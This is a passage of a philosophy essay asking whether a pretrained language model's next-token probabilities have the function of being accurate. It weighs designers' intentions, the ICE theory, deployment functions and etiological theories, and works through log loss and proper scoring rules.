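# Whose function is it? Designers' intentions, training, and whether a language model's outputs aim at accuracy

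## Functions, log loss and the question of whose aim it is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Suppose engineers train such a network on log loss, a penalty whose average is lowest when the probabilities are accurate. Someone then types "The match was called off because of the", and the network outputs 0.7 for "rain". That output is accurate if sentences like this one continue with "rain" about seven times in ten, and inaccurate if they do so four times in ten. A stopped clock is defective whether or not anyone minds. Is an inaccurate 0.7 defective in the same way, or is it only a number that the engineers would have liked to be different? Anyone who calls it defective has to say why it was supposed to be accurate. Candidates include the intentions of the engineers who chose the penalty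 and the training process that shaped the network under it.

Philosophers of biology and of technology have argued for about half a century over what gives a thing a function, meaning what it is for. (The "function" in "loss function" is the mathematical sense of the word.) They mostly had hearts, chairs and can openers in mind. A trained network fits their categories awkwardly, because engineers choose the training objective but do not design the internal parts that training produces.

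### Functions, malfunctions and roles

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise with equal regularity, but pumping is its function and the noise is a side effect. The same contrast holds for artifacts. *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* (Artiga) gives the example of a fan that cools a laptop and hums, and *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009) gives the example of a car that carries people and pollutes the air. So how often or reliably a thing has an effect does not settle whether that effect is its function.

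Things can also fail to perform their functions. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives the examples of a can opener that will not open any can and a diseased heart that cannot pump. We call the can opener broken and the heart sick because each still has its function. A function that a thing can have without performing it is called a proper function. Millikan ties the term to her own historical account of where such functions come from, but others use it more neutrally. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, uses it for what an artifact ought to do. The neutral use is better here because the source of the "ought" is what is in dispute.

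Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, describes this "ought" as a standard against which a thing's actual performance can be measured. The standard is not moral. Eaton uses it, among other things, to distinguish malfunctioning from having no function at all. A pebble that fails to predict "rain" is not malfunctioning, because it does not have the function of predicting. Similarly, if the network's outputs have no accuracy function, an output of 0.7 where the true frequency is 0.4 differs from that frequency but is not a malfunction.

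Scientists often talk of functions without any such standard. *Functional analysis*, a 1975 paper by the philosopher Robert Cummins, describes how they explain a capacity of a whole system by the simpler capacities of its parts, much as one explains how an assembly line makes a product by listing what each station does. Relative to such an explanation, a part has a role function if it can play a certain role in the system and the explanation correctly appeals to its playing that role. The heart functions as a pump relative to an account of how the circulatory system moves food, oxygen and wastes. Cummins accepts that if some psychological disposition turned out to depend on the heart's steady thump, the heart would function as a noise-maker relative to an account of that disposition. But he thinks talk of functions has more point the simpler the parts are compared with the capacity they explain,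 the more they differ from it in kind, and the more complex their organisation is, which he admits is a matter of degree.

The concept of a role function applies well to neural networks. If a cluster of units tracks the grammatical subject of a sentence, and a good explanation of the network's predictions relies on that fact, then tracking the subject is the cluster's role function, whatever the network's designers intended. Cummins set designers' intentions aside because real and intended functions may differ. His examples in 1975 already included complex computers.

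The drawback of role functions is that they include no standard of success. On Cummins's definition, a part has a role function only if it can perform it, so the useless can opener does not function as a can opener. Millikan adds that clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle although they have no purpose. De Ridder makes a related point about the Newcomen steam engine. From the laws of physics, the engine's build and the movements of its parts, one can work out that it is able to drive a water pump, but not that this is its purpose. A guitar can likewise smash a loudspeaker, but that is not its purpose. The same should hold for a network. A complete account of how its weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts) lead from the sentence about the match to 0.7 would not show whether 0.7 was a mistake.

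### What a theory of artifact function has to explain

We need a theory to explain where the standard comes from, and we need some agreement on what such theories should explain before we can compare them. Houkes and Vermaas (2010) propose four requirements for these theories in *Technical Functions*.

A theory of function should distinguish an artifact's few lasting proper functions from its temporary, accidental ones. Chairs are for sitting on, though people also stand on them to change light bulbs. Warranties that exclude improper use depend on this kind of distinction. Similarly, someone might use a language model to compress files or warm a small room without either becoming its proper function.

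The theory must also allow for malfunction, where a thing has a proper function but doesn't perform it. For the network, this is the most important requirement, because an accuracy function that disappeared whenever the output was inaccurate could not serve as a standard.

Houkes and Vermaas also require some physical support for the claim that a thing has a given function, even when the thing is faulty. In de Ridder's example, a mad designer sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. His intention does not make the result a spacecraft, because matchsticks could never form one. A language model easily meets this requirement as a predictor of text, because its outputs are probabilities over tokens and its measured loss falls during training. It would not meet the requirement as a forecaster of earthquakes from poems just because a developer announced that purpose.

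The last requirement, innovation, is that a new kind of artifact should be able to have a function from the start. In Artiga's example, the first zipper was already for fastening two edges of cloth, though it wasn't copied from an earlier one. A network with a new architecture is in much the same position when its training ends.

Houkes and Vermaas concede that their choice of these requirements is to some extent arbitrary, and they invite anyone who disagrees to build a rival list and a rival theory. Eaton's list includes changes of function over time and consistency with the natural sciences. Artiga adds phantom functions, his term for functions that nothing of the kind has ever been able to perform. For example, the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet, is for warding off the evil eye, though there is no evil eye. The amulet is supposed to have its function and the matchstick spacecraft is not,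 which is puzzling because neither can do what its maker meant it to do. Perhaps the long practice of making and wearing amulets explains the difference, but then function does not depend on intention alone.

The four requirements do not settle which theory is right either. *Of marigold beer* (2003), a reply to an earlier statement of them, argues that theories which rely on intention and leave out reproduction fail the first requirement, including the theory Vermaas and Houkes offered. The requirements do help show the drawbacks each theory incurs in reaching its verdict on the network.

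### Training and log loss

In pretraining, a language model outputs probabilities for each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to lower the log loss on the token that actually came next. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further using example answers, ratings or automatic checks. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) shows that the objective changes within post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, still minimises log loss. Reinforcement learning, which nearly all current models go through last, instead raises the probability of whatever is rewarded, however rare that is in the data. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri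 and colleagues (2025) trained one model on this reward and another on a version that also scored the model's stated confidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 for the first model and 0.03 for the second. The case for an accuracy aim is therefore simplest for a model fresh from pretraining, and the 0.7 for "rain" is best read as coming from one.

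Log loss itself is easy to state. If the model gave probability q(x) to the token x that occurred, the loss is

−ln q(x).

A model that gave "rain" 0.7 loses 0.357 if "rain" comes next; had it given "rain" 0.01, it would lose 4.605. The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms. Now let p be the true distribution, so that p(x) is how often x really follows. The average loss is then

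−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) is the entropy of p, and D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p. The entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is in itself, and nothing the model outputs can change it. Only the divergence depends on q.

The divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q(x)/p(x), multiplying by p(x) and summing over the tokens that can occur gives −D(p‖q) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x). The right-hand side is at most zero because the q's sum to no more than 1 and the p's sum to exactly 1. Equality requires q(x) = p(x) for every token, so the average loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

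Statisticians call a way of scoring probabilities with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, where in 1950 Glenn Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest. His score, which is also proper, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Damani and colleagues added it to their reward.

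Take "rain" and everything else as the only two outcomes, and let the true probability of "rain" be 0.7.

| Reported probability of "rain" | Loss if "rain" follows | Loss if something else follows | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 lowers the loss by a quarter of a nat seven times in ten and raises it by 1.1 nats the other three times. The average loss rises by 0.154 nats, which is the divergence. Other penalties that look sensible can favor exaggeration. Suppose the loss were 1 − q(x), so that each extra point of probability on what occurred reduced the loss by the same amount. Reporting 0.7 would then give an average loss of 0.42, while reporting 1.0 would give the lowest possible average, 0.30.

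Real networks never reach the minimum loss exactly, and there is no single measure of how accurate an imperfect forecast is. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules agree on the best forecast but can rank imperfect ones differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and one model reports 0.01% while another reports 5%. The Brier score favours the first model, whose error is about a quarter the size. Log loss favours the second (0.025 nats above the minimum, against 0.036), because it very heavily penalises near-certainty that turns out wrong. Engineers who choose log loss are therefore also choosing which inaccuracies count as worse.

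### What the mathematics leaves open

We can infer from this which output scores best, but not that the output's function is to score well, because the inequality holds for any q, wherever it came from. A gauge with its needle jammed at 0.7 would also get an average loss of 0.611, but nobody would say the jam aims at accuracy. A soap film settles into the shape with the least area its frame allows, but having a small area is not the film's function.

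Waghmare and Ziegel distinguish two uses of the inequality that defines a proper scoring rule. In a forecasting contest, a forecaster has a belief and wants a low penalty, and a proper rule makes it in her interest to report what she believes. In estimation, one starts with a family of possible models and a body of data, and picks the model with the lowest average score. Pretraining is a case of estimation, where the theory requires neither a belief nor a wish for a low penalty. People usually explain scoring rules with a forecaster, so it is easy to miss that she had her belief and her wish before the rule was applied. Someone who argues that a network trained on log loss must be reporting its credences, or degrees of belief, is assuming a forecaster that the estimation setting does not supply.

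Unlike the jammed gauge, though, the network has its weights because earlier adjustments lowered the loss, and that difference may matter. Whether such a history is enough for a function depends on where functions come from. Intentionalist theories base functions on the plans of makers and users, and etiological theories base them on a past of copying and selection. Even the makers' plans are less obvious than they seem, since developers may care little about next-token probabilities for their own sake and use log loss because it produces capable models. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) starts from the puzzle of why such a local objective should teach a network so much.

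Even if the outputs have the function of being accurate, that function might not be the model's own. A thermometer that reads ten degrees too high is defective because its readings are supposed to be accurate, but few people would say the thermometer is aiming at anything. The standard comes from the people who make and use it, and perhaps its readings are about temperature only because of those people too. Philosophers call aboutness that doesn't depend on others in this way original intentionality, and they disagree over whether an artifact can have it.

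Whether the 0.7 is accurate also depends on what it is taken to estimate. Log loss compares it with the token that came next in a text, so it is most naturally read as an estimate of how often writers continue such a sentence with "rain". A person who saw the 0.7 on the screen might well take it for the chance that it had rained. If writers blame the weather more often than it is the actual cause, these two numbers differ, and an output can be accurate about only one of them.

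## Functions that come from makers' and users' intentions

Perhaps the most familiar account of an artifact's function is that it comes from the purpose someone made the artifact for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as the standard definition that artifacts are objects people make intentionally to accomplish some purpose, and traces it to Aristotle's contrast between things that exist by nature and things that exist by craft. In the simplest intentionalist theory of function, an artifact's function is whatever its maker meant it to do. An inaccurate probability of 0.7 for "rain" is then a defect if the network's makers meant its probabilities to be accurate, but not otherwise.

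Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes accounts on which an artifact is what its original authors intended it to be, and counts designers, inventors, builders and producers as authors. A language model has many authors in this sense, and they may not all have wanted the same thing. They include the researchers who chose its architecture and loss, the staff who gathered its training text and the executives who paid for it.

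### The case for intentions

Eaton, who rejects intentionalism, calls it the dominant view wherever the philosophical literature on function discusses artifacts at all. Valerie Hardcastle, who defends it, thinks we need only talk to the engineers to learn what a microwave oven is for. The view matches how people often make things. Someone has a need, plans how to meet it, and shapes some material until it meets that need.

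The theory easily explains how new things can have functions. The first zipper had the function of fastening cloth before any other zipper existed, because its inventor built it for that purpose. Things that are never copied can have functions too, such as a wooden guide that a carpenter builds for one job and then burns. On this view, a research network that a team trains once and deletes a week later can have a function, provided the team had a purpose for it.

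Malfunction is no harder to explain, because the plan for a thing still exists when the thing fails. De Ridder imagines commuting by car for a year without trouble until one morning it will not start. He wants to say that the car ought to start. The year of reliable use supports that claim, but he thinks the better support is that competent engineers designed and built the car to transport people, and he would be entitled to the claim even on the first day. He compares this with a parent who regularly lulls a child to sleep by driving. If the child stays awake one day, the parent might also say that the car ought to have worked, but this "ought" has much less force because nobody designed the car to put children to sleep.

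Engineers also talk about functions constantly. Kroes (2010), in *Theories of Technical Functions*, finds it hard to imagine how they could avoid this, since they assume that the things they design and maintain have functions, down to the components. They don't agree on a definition. Some engineering texts define function as purpose, others as the part of a device's behaviour that its designer intended, and others as behaviour that helps to meet a need. But all these definitions refer to what people want from the device, roughly as an intentionalist would expect.

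### Accidents and impossible plans

The simple theory does badly when the maker had no plan, or had the wrong one. Eaton lists such cases. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a new refrigerant, and synthetic dye from a failed attempt to make a malaria treatment. Popsicles began with a fruit drink that Frank Epperson left outside on a freezing night with a stick in it. Thomas Edison did have plans for his 1877 phonograph, including dictation, talking books for the blind and preserving the last words of the dying. Music was almost an afterthought, and he still resisted that use when he entered the phonograph business a decade later.

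An intentionalist can reply that in each of these cases someone noticed what the thing could do and then decided to make it or use it for that. Eaton largely agrees about the facts and accepts that makers usually do the selecting. They disagree about whether the function comes from that decision or from the reproduction that follows it. But the reply changes the theory, because the function now comes from what somebody later picked the thing out for, rather than from what the maker had in mind while making it. The theory seems to need this change anyway to cover language models. If a network trained to predict text turns out to translate well, and a company then sells it as a translator, it is natural to say that translating has become one of its functions.

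De Ridder's matchstick spacecraft raises a different problem, because its maker has a definite plan that no arrangement of matchsticks could carry out. One way to exclude it is to require success. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, defends the view that something is an artifact of a certain kind only if it is the successful product of an intention to make a thing of that kind. His claim is about kinds, and it would have to be weakened to serve as an account of function, because opening cans is the function even of a can opener that leaves the factory unable to open any. The intentionalist needs a condition that excludes the spacecraft but not the can opener.

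### The ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas (2010) make the most developed attempt in *The ICE-function theory*, a chapter of the book in which they proposed the four requirements. ICE stands for the three kinds of theory they combine: intentional, causal-role (Cummins's) and evolutionist. Their central notion is the use plan, a considered series of actions toward a goal, at least one of which involves manipulating the artifact. A plan for a kettle might be to fill it, switch it on and pour. Designers develop such plans along with the objects, and users can invent their own.

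De Ridder sets out the 2004 version of the theory, which gives three conditions for being justified in ascribing a capacity to an artifact as its function, relative to a use plan and a body of evidence.

- I: the person believes that the artifact has the capacity when someone uses it according to the plan, and that if the plan succeeds, it succeeds partly because of that capacity.
- C: the person can justify both beliefs from the evidence.
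- E: the people who developed the plan intentionally selected the artifact for that capacity and intentionally communicated the plan to others.

One use plan for a network fresh from pretraining is to type in the beginning of a sentence, read off the probabilities, and treat them as estimates of how often writers continue it in each way. Suppose an engineer believes that the network can give roughly accurate probabilities and that the plan works because of this. She can justify her belief by measuring the network's log loss on text outside its training data. If she also chose this network over others because its probabilities were more accurate, and published instructions for using it, then she is justified in ascribing to it the function of giving accurate probabilities, relative to this plan.

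The spacecraft fails condition C, since no respectable evidence supports the builder's belief. The evidence doesn't have to be technical; according to De Ridder, an engineer will usually rely on scientific explanations and tests of prototypes, but an inexperienced user can rely on having read the packaging. Because the theory requires justified belief and not knowledge, a person can also ascribe a function to something broken. In De Ridder's example, a practical joker has removed the microphone from a telephone. The owner, who doesn't know this, is still justified in thinking that the phone is for conversations at a distance.

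Once the owner discovers that the phone is broken, he no longer believes that it has the capacity, so he fails condition I and the phone seems to lose its function. To avoid this, De Ridder changes the condition so that the person must believe that the phone has the capacity or should have it. A phone should have the capacity if it would have worked without the interference, or if it ought to work given what the designers communicated about it.

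For a network, only what the designers communicated is likely to help. Suppose the engineer discovers that writers follow "The match was called off because of the" with "rain" four times in ten, not seven. Nobody tampered with the network, and it never had the right number, so there is no interference to subtract. She can say that the output should have been 0.4 only because she and her colleagues selected the network for accurate probabilities and told people to expect them. This seems acceptable, but it means that the standard for a correct output depends entirely on the designers.

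Röhl and Jansen (2014), in *Why functions are not special dispositions*, see a more general tension here. If a theory lets a thing keep its function after losing the matching capacity, it weakens the tie to physical structure that was supposed to exclude the spacecraft. Houkes and Vermaas acknowledge the tension and think they have resolved it for artifacts. In Röhl and Jansen's summary, the solution optimistically assumes that designers and users don't assign functions that nothing supports, and it relies on a history of maintenance and repair to help separate what is broken from what never had the function. Language models have less of that history than cars do. Developers who dislike a network's probabilities usually train it further or replace it, and neither is much like putting a microphone back.

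Beth Preston's objection in *Of marigold beer* also looks serious. She argues that theories of this kind cannot separate proper functions from accidental ones. Suppose a student works out that running a language model overnight on an old computer will keep a small room warm, picks a large model because it produces more heat, and posts the instructions online. This satisfies all three conditions, so heating the room is as much a function of the model as predicting text, relative to the student's plan. Defenders can add that some plans have special standing. De Ridder gives this standing to the plans of competent designers, and to new uses that have gradually become widespread and standard. The appeal to competent designers keeps the theory intentionalist, but widespread use brings in a history of repetition, which Preston thought was missing.

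### Can a purpose get into an object?

Eaton's objection is more basic. Intentions may help to cause an artifact, but they are states of the maker's mind, and it would take "magic or something like it" to transfer them to an inanimate object. On this view, intentionalism conflicts with natural science, even if makers are a good guide to function in practice.

The objection is strong against the view that making a thing puts a purpose inside it, but Houkes and Vermaas's theory doesn't require this. On their theory, as De Ridder puts it somewhat crudely, artifacts don't have functions by themselves but acquire them in a context of plans, users and designers. A bicycle can belong to someone without containing any ownership, and having a function could be a similar relation. De Ridder also points out that theories of biological function appeal to facts beyond the object, such as what its ancestors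 did. Eaton's preferred theory does so too, since it bases function on a history of selection. A fork's ancestry is no more inside the fork than its designer's plans are, so if the charge of magic worked against relations to minds, it would also work against relations to the past, unless some further premise set them apart.

The complaint still leaves a question about authority. If the function is a relation between the object and some people's plans, why should those plans set a standard for the object and not just describe what the people would like? According to Röhl and Jansen, Maarten Franssen suggests that "supposed to" expresses only a rational expectation. They reply that we also have rational expectations about a dropped stone, which has no function. De Ridder would answer that users are entitled to more than a prediction, because we expect designers to be skilled and truthful, the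 law supports this expectation, and designers who fail us face sanctions. That does distinguish the car from the stone. But these entitlements are claims that users have against engineers, so if the network gives a bad probability, the engineer, not the network, may have let somebody down.

### Chatbots that were designed to tell the truth

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, applies design intentions directly to language models. His opponents think that a chatbot's sentences are not true or false, and that people only interpret them that way, much as diviners interpreted sheep livers as messages about the future. The philosopher Steffen Koch had replied to this view that names in a chatbot's output inherit their reference from the training texts. He relied on Saul Kripke's account, in which a speaker can refer to Einstein, even while believing falsehoods about him, because other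 speakers passed the name along in a chain that goes back to him. Wheeler does not think training forms such a chain, because the algorithm uses the texts only as data about which words follow which, as a researcher might count how often "and" appears in philosophy books without caring about their content.

Wheeler thinks the sentences can still be true or false, because the designers built the system to produce true sentences relevant to people's queries. He compares it to his thermostat, which displays the temperature as 70.3 degrees. The thermostat has no intentions, but its designers meant it to display truths, and it does when it works as intended.

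Wheeler has a good example of how designers' intentions can cover a sentence that nobody foresaw. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, to which their bank sends automatic messages for "Samuel". Each message is about only one of them, though no one at the bank has either man in mind. The standing arrangements between the bank, its programmers and its clients are enough to determine which one. Similarly, engineers who want a network's probabilities to be accurate in general also want its probability for "rain" to be accurate, even if they never think about cancelled matches.

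He also considers an untrained duplicate of a language model, assembled by chance, and thinks its output would not contain truths. This case supports design intentions less than it seems to, because the duplicate lacks both the designers and the human texts, and Wheeler himself holds that the texts matter. People's intuitions about chance duplicates also differ. Juvshik has to explain away the intuition that a chance duplicate of an artifact would itself be an artifact. Wheeler's example is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that a thermometer assembled by lightning would still be wrong when it read ten degrees too high.

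Even if Wheeler is right, his conclusion doesn't carry over to the 0.7 probability that the network gave "rain" after pretraining. He is discussing a finished product that answers questions in sentences, and the relevant intention is that the answers be true. The people who built the network might have wanted true answers from the eventual chatbot without having any particular view about this number. To know whether they meant the probability to be accurate, we have to look at why they chose log loss.

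### What engineers want from log loss

One common reason is statistical. The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn, and taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum of log losses:

−ln [q(x₁) q(x₂) … q(xₙ)] = −ln q(x₁) − ln q(x₂) − … − ln q(xₙ),

where each q is the probability given the tokens before. So the weights with the lowest total log loss are the ones that make the observed text most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood and use it to fit all kinds of models. An engineer can choose log loss because it is the usual way to fit a model to data, without thinking of the outputs as forecasts.

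Another reason is that log loss is easy to minimise. A language model computes a score z(x) for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities q(x) proportional to e raised to the power z(x). Training changes the weights according to how the loss responds to small changes in these scores. If the model gives "rain" probability q, the slope of log loss with respect to the score for "rain" is q − 1 if "rain" comes next and q if it does not. When q is 0.7, training pushes the score up with a strength of 0.3 if "rain" comes next and down with a strength of 0.7 if it does not.

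The Brier score is also proper, but in the two-outcome case it hardly corrects a network that is badly wrong. If the network gives "rain" a probability of 0.01 and "rain" comes next, the slope of the log loss is −0.99, while the slope of the Brier score is −2 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about −0.02. An engineer might well prefer log loss for this reason. Both scores reward accurate probabilities, so that reward cannot be why she prefers log loss.

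The two considerations are hard to separate in practice, though. If the true probability of "rain" is p, the average slope of the log loss is

p(q − 1) + (1 − p)q = q − p,

which is zero only when the network's probability is the true one. The convenient training signal is, on average, the size of the inaccuracy. But an intention is narrower than its known consequences. A designer who installs a powerful laptop fan knows that it will hum and does not intend the hum. An engineer could likewise know that log loss favours accurate probabilities, choose it only because training runs smoothly, and regard the accuracy as a by-product. On an intentionalist theory her network's probabilities would have no accuracy function, though its weights might be identical to those of a colleague who wanted good forecasts.

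Most developers probably want accuracy as a means to a model that can later write code or answer questions. Accuracy can still be a function, just as a gear's function is to turn even though the clockmaker doesn't want it to turn for its own sake. If developers believe that a network acquires its useful abilities by predicting text accurately, and choose log loss for that reason, then they intend accuracy as a means. Their behaviour gives some evidence that they do. They routinely compare networks by their log loss on text kept out of training and keep the designs that do better, which is close to selecting the network for a capacity, as condition E requires.

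However, makers may intend the probabilities to be accurate only during training. When a chatbot writes, its operators often sharpen the probabilities before drawing a token by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature, set below 1. If the only two possible tokens had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 would change these to about 0.84 and 0.16. These operators don't want the final probabilities to match how writers continue the sentence, but they may still rely on the original 0.7 being about right, since the adjustment starts from it.

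### A published statement of intended behaviour

Outsiders rarely know what a team had in mind when it chose a loss function, but some companies publish what they want from the finished system. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, including that they should be honest with users. This is fairly good evidence for something like the intention that Wheeler attributes to designers. A company that publishes such a document has also told users what to expect, so a chatbot that deceives them fails to serve a purpose its makers declared.

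A public statement that a chatbot should be honest is much weaker evidence about log loss. Honesty is a standard for what a chatbot tells people, and a chatbot can answer honestly even if the token probabilities behind its answers match no frequency in anyone's writing. A public statement can also express an aspiration, or reassure customers and regulators, without describing what the engineers selected the model for. In the ICE theory, communicating a plan satisfies only half of condition E.

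A further difficulty is that a company can revise its statement without changing a model already in service. If a system's function comes from the current plans of those who deploy it, that function may change overnight while the weights stay the same. An intentionalist can accept this, since a chapel can become a concert hall without any building work. But it would be odd to say that what the model itself aims at has changed.

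### Parts that nobody designed

The intentions discussed so far concern whole systems or their outputs, but a trained network also has internal parts that no engineer put there, such as the cluster of units that tracks the grammatical subject of a sentence. Hurshman (2024), in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, denies that the components of opaque networks have functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. On the ICE theory, the cluster has no such function because an engineer who has never heard of it doesn't believe that it has any capacity, cannot justify such a belief, and did not select it for anything.

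*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, replies by starting with whole systems. An AI system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. So a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its developers trained it on another task, such as predicting the next token. A component then has the function of doing something if doing it contributes to the system's function, even if no one knows about the component. For example, the Romans made concrete that is unusually durable in seawater, and researchers found in 2017 that this is because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans had no conception of such structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals served that purpose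 by forming the plates.

The example does show that a part can have a function connected with an intention even when nobody understands the mechanism. If Hurshman's argument requires that a part can serve a purpose only when someone has beliefs about that part, the concrete is a counterexample, or at least a case where most people would willingly say what the minerals are for. But intentions aren't the only possible explanation of this function. The Romans presumably kept using mixtures that had lasted, so a philosopher who derives functions from past success can also explain why forming plates is the minerals' function.

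The definition may also be too generous. Eaton repeats a case from Larry Wright in which a small nut comes loose in an engine and falls under a valve-adjustment screw, where it corrects a badly adjusted valve. The nut now contributes to what people use the engine for by adjusting the valve, so the deployment account counts that as its function. Wright and Eaton think it is a lucky accident. A defender could accept the nut's new function, and this may be less strange for networks, where every useful part arose without anyone placing it. But then the account gives no way to distinguish a part that belongs in the system from one that just happens to help.

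The more serious problem is malfunction. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* claims an advantage over Cummins's role functions here, because the whole system is supposed to behave in a certain way, so a component that fails to make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning. But by the paper's definition, a component has the function only if it contributes, so one that fails to contribute has no function to fail at. The useless can opener raised the same difficulty for Cummins. The word "characteristic" suggests a repair: give a component the function of doing what it usually does to help the system. If the cluster keeps track of the subject in most sentences but loses it in very long ones, it malfunctions in the long ones, and perhaps misrepresents what the subject is.

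That repair would work for occasional failures of a mostly reliable part. It doesn't help with a part that has never worked, and it is unclear how often a part must work for that to count as usual. Eaton notes that many things rarely perform their functions. Most shotgun pellets hit nothing, and one survey found that only one paper clip in ten ever holds papers together. We know what a defective paper clip is for because there are other paper clips. But a cluster of units in one network may have no counterpart elsewhere, so if it tracks the subject 40% of the time, there may be no fact about whether it is a poor subject-tracker or a good detector of something else.

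The same abstract also favors deployment functions because they suit researchers who study the insides of networks. Those researchers mostly want to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people now use the systems for, and they care little about how a part arose. This is a plausible description of their work, but it supports using deployment functions in that work more than it supports the claim that such functions settle what a part represents. The account does offer a kind of role function, in which people's purposes determine which capacity is to be explained. The cluster ought to track the subject in the sense that the system will do what people want only if the cluster tracks it.

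### Whether the 0.7 has to be accurate

If makers' intentions are enough for a function, then the outputs of a network trained on log loss aim at accuracy whenever its makers intended them to be accurate. Many developers probably do intend this for a model fresh from pretraining, at least as a means. The 0.7 for "rain" is then defective if writers continue the sentence with "rain" only four times in ten. But an engineer who chose log loss only because it trains well has not given her network's outputs this aim, and they don't acquire it just because log loss is a proper scoring rule.

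Users can add an aim that the makers never had. Suppose a linguist uses the second engineer's network to measure how predictable each word of a novel is. The outputs now have the deployment function of being accurate about how writers continue their sentences, and an inaccurate probability of 0.7 spoils her measurements. Whether this is also a proper function depends on how much authority a single user has. Eaton would compare the linguist to someone who uses a fork only to scrub pots, since the fork is still a utensil for eating. The comparison would be less convincing if linguists everywhere used the network this way.

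A deployment can also give the same probabilities a different function. When people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, they see sentences, and the token probabilities are only an internal step. The probabilities contribute to correct answers by favouring the tokens that make up those answers. If most writers get a date wrong, a network that matched their habits exactly would put most of its probability on the wrong date. That would be a failure for the purpose of answering questions, even if the network scored well on log loss.

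In all of these cases the weights can be exactly the same, and only the intentions of the engineer, the linguist or the company differ. If all of these people stopped caring about accuracy, an intentionalist would have no reason left to call the 0.7 a mistake.

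## Functions that come from a history of copying and selection

On etiological theories, a thing's function is whichever past effect explains why it, or its kind, came to exist or survived. A spoon in an abandoned house is still for carrying food to the mouth, even if its maker and owners are long dead, because people kept making spoons that carried food well. Similarly, if engineers stop caring whether a network's probabilities are accurate, that does not change why they originally kept the network.

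### From Wright's formula to lines of copies

Crilly (2010), in *The roles that artefacts play*, quotes Larry Wright's early formula from 1973. The function of X is Z if "X is there because it does Z" and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Bamford (2021), in *Function and forethought in design*, discusses one of Wright's examples, a row of spikes on top of a gate. The spikes' function is to ward off intruders, because that is both why they are there and a consequence of their being there. If they also drip rust down the wall, that is a side effect, since it doesn't explain why they are there.

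Wright's formula is too broad. Artiga repeats a case from Christopher Boorse in which a farmer doesn't kill a hornet because its buzzing frightens him. The buzzing continues because it frightens him, but frightening him hardly seems to be its function. The formula also misses some functions. Spikes that have rusted through are still for warding off intruders, even though they no longer ward off anyone. Wright denies that his "because" is short for a claim about what things like X did in the past, and Millikan objects that she cannot see how a thing's present effect could cause its present existence.

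In Millikan's theory, a thing's function depends on its history. A thing has a direct proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that had a certain effect, partly because of the features it copies, and if it exists because they had that effect. A new spoon is a copy of older spoons that carried food, partly because of their bowls, and it exists because they did so. Its function is therefore to carry food, even if it leaves the factory with a hole in it.

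Copying requires more than resemblance, so a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar. MacIntyre (2015), in *Material Culture and Technological Determinism*, sets out the stricter condition from Millikan's 1984 book: if the original had differed in the relevant feature, the process linking it to the copy would have made the copy differ in the same way. The feature must also correlate with the effect in a group that includes things without the feature, and this correlation must help explain why the present thing exists. For spoons, that group might include flat sticks, which are useless for soup.

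Something can have a function that it rarely performs. MacIntyre repeats Millikan's example of sperm, almost none of which ever meet an egg. So an etiologist who thinks a network's outputs have the function of being accurate does not have to show that most of them are accurate.

The theory implies that if a molecule-for-molecule double of you formed by accident, its heart would not have the function of pumping blood, because the double would have no ancestors. This strikes many people as wrong, but Millikan accepts it. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold and says that she is describing what functions really are rather than how people use the word, as a chemist does when saying that water is H₂O. By the same reasoning, a thermometer assembled by lightning would not be wrong when it read ten degrees too high.

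### Patterns of use

Beth Preston adapts the theory to artifacts by giving users a larger role. In the 2009 definition that Crilly quotes, an artifact has the proper function of producing an effect if that effect helps explain the main ways people have used earlier artifacts of its type, and if that use contributed to the reproduction of those artifacts. The definition does not include the designer's intention. According to Bamford, Preston thinks it would be arbitrary to give designers' intentions more weight than users'.

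Bamford's best counterexample is the fire escape. Tenants in nineteenth-century New York stored belongings, dried washing and slept on fire escapes, many of which were too dangerous to climb down. Landlords still put them up because the law required it. So their function was escape from fire, even though tenants mainly used them for domestic purposes.

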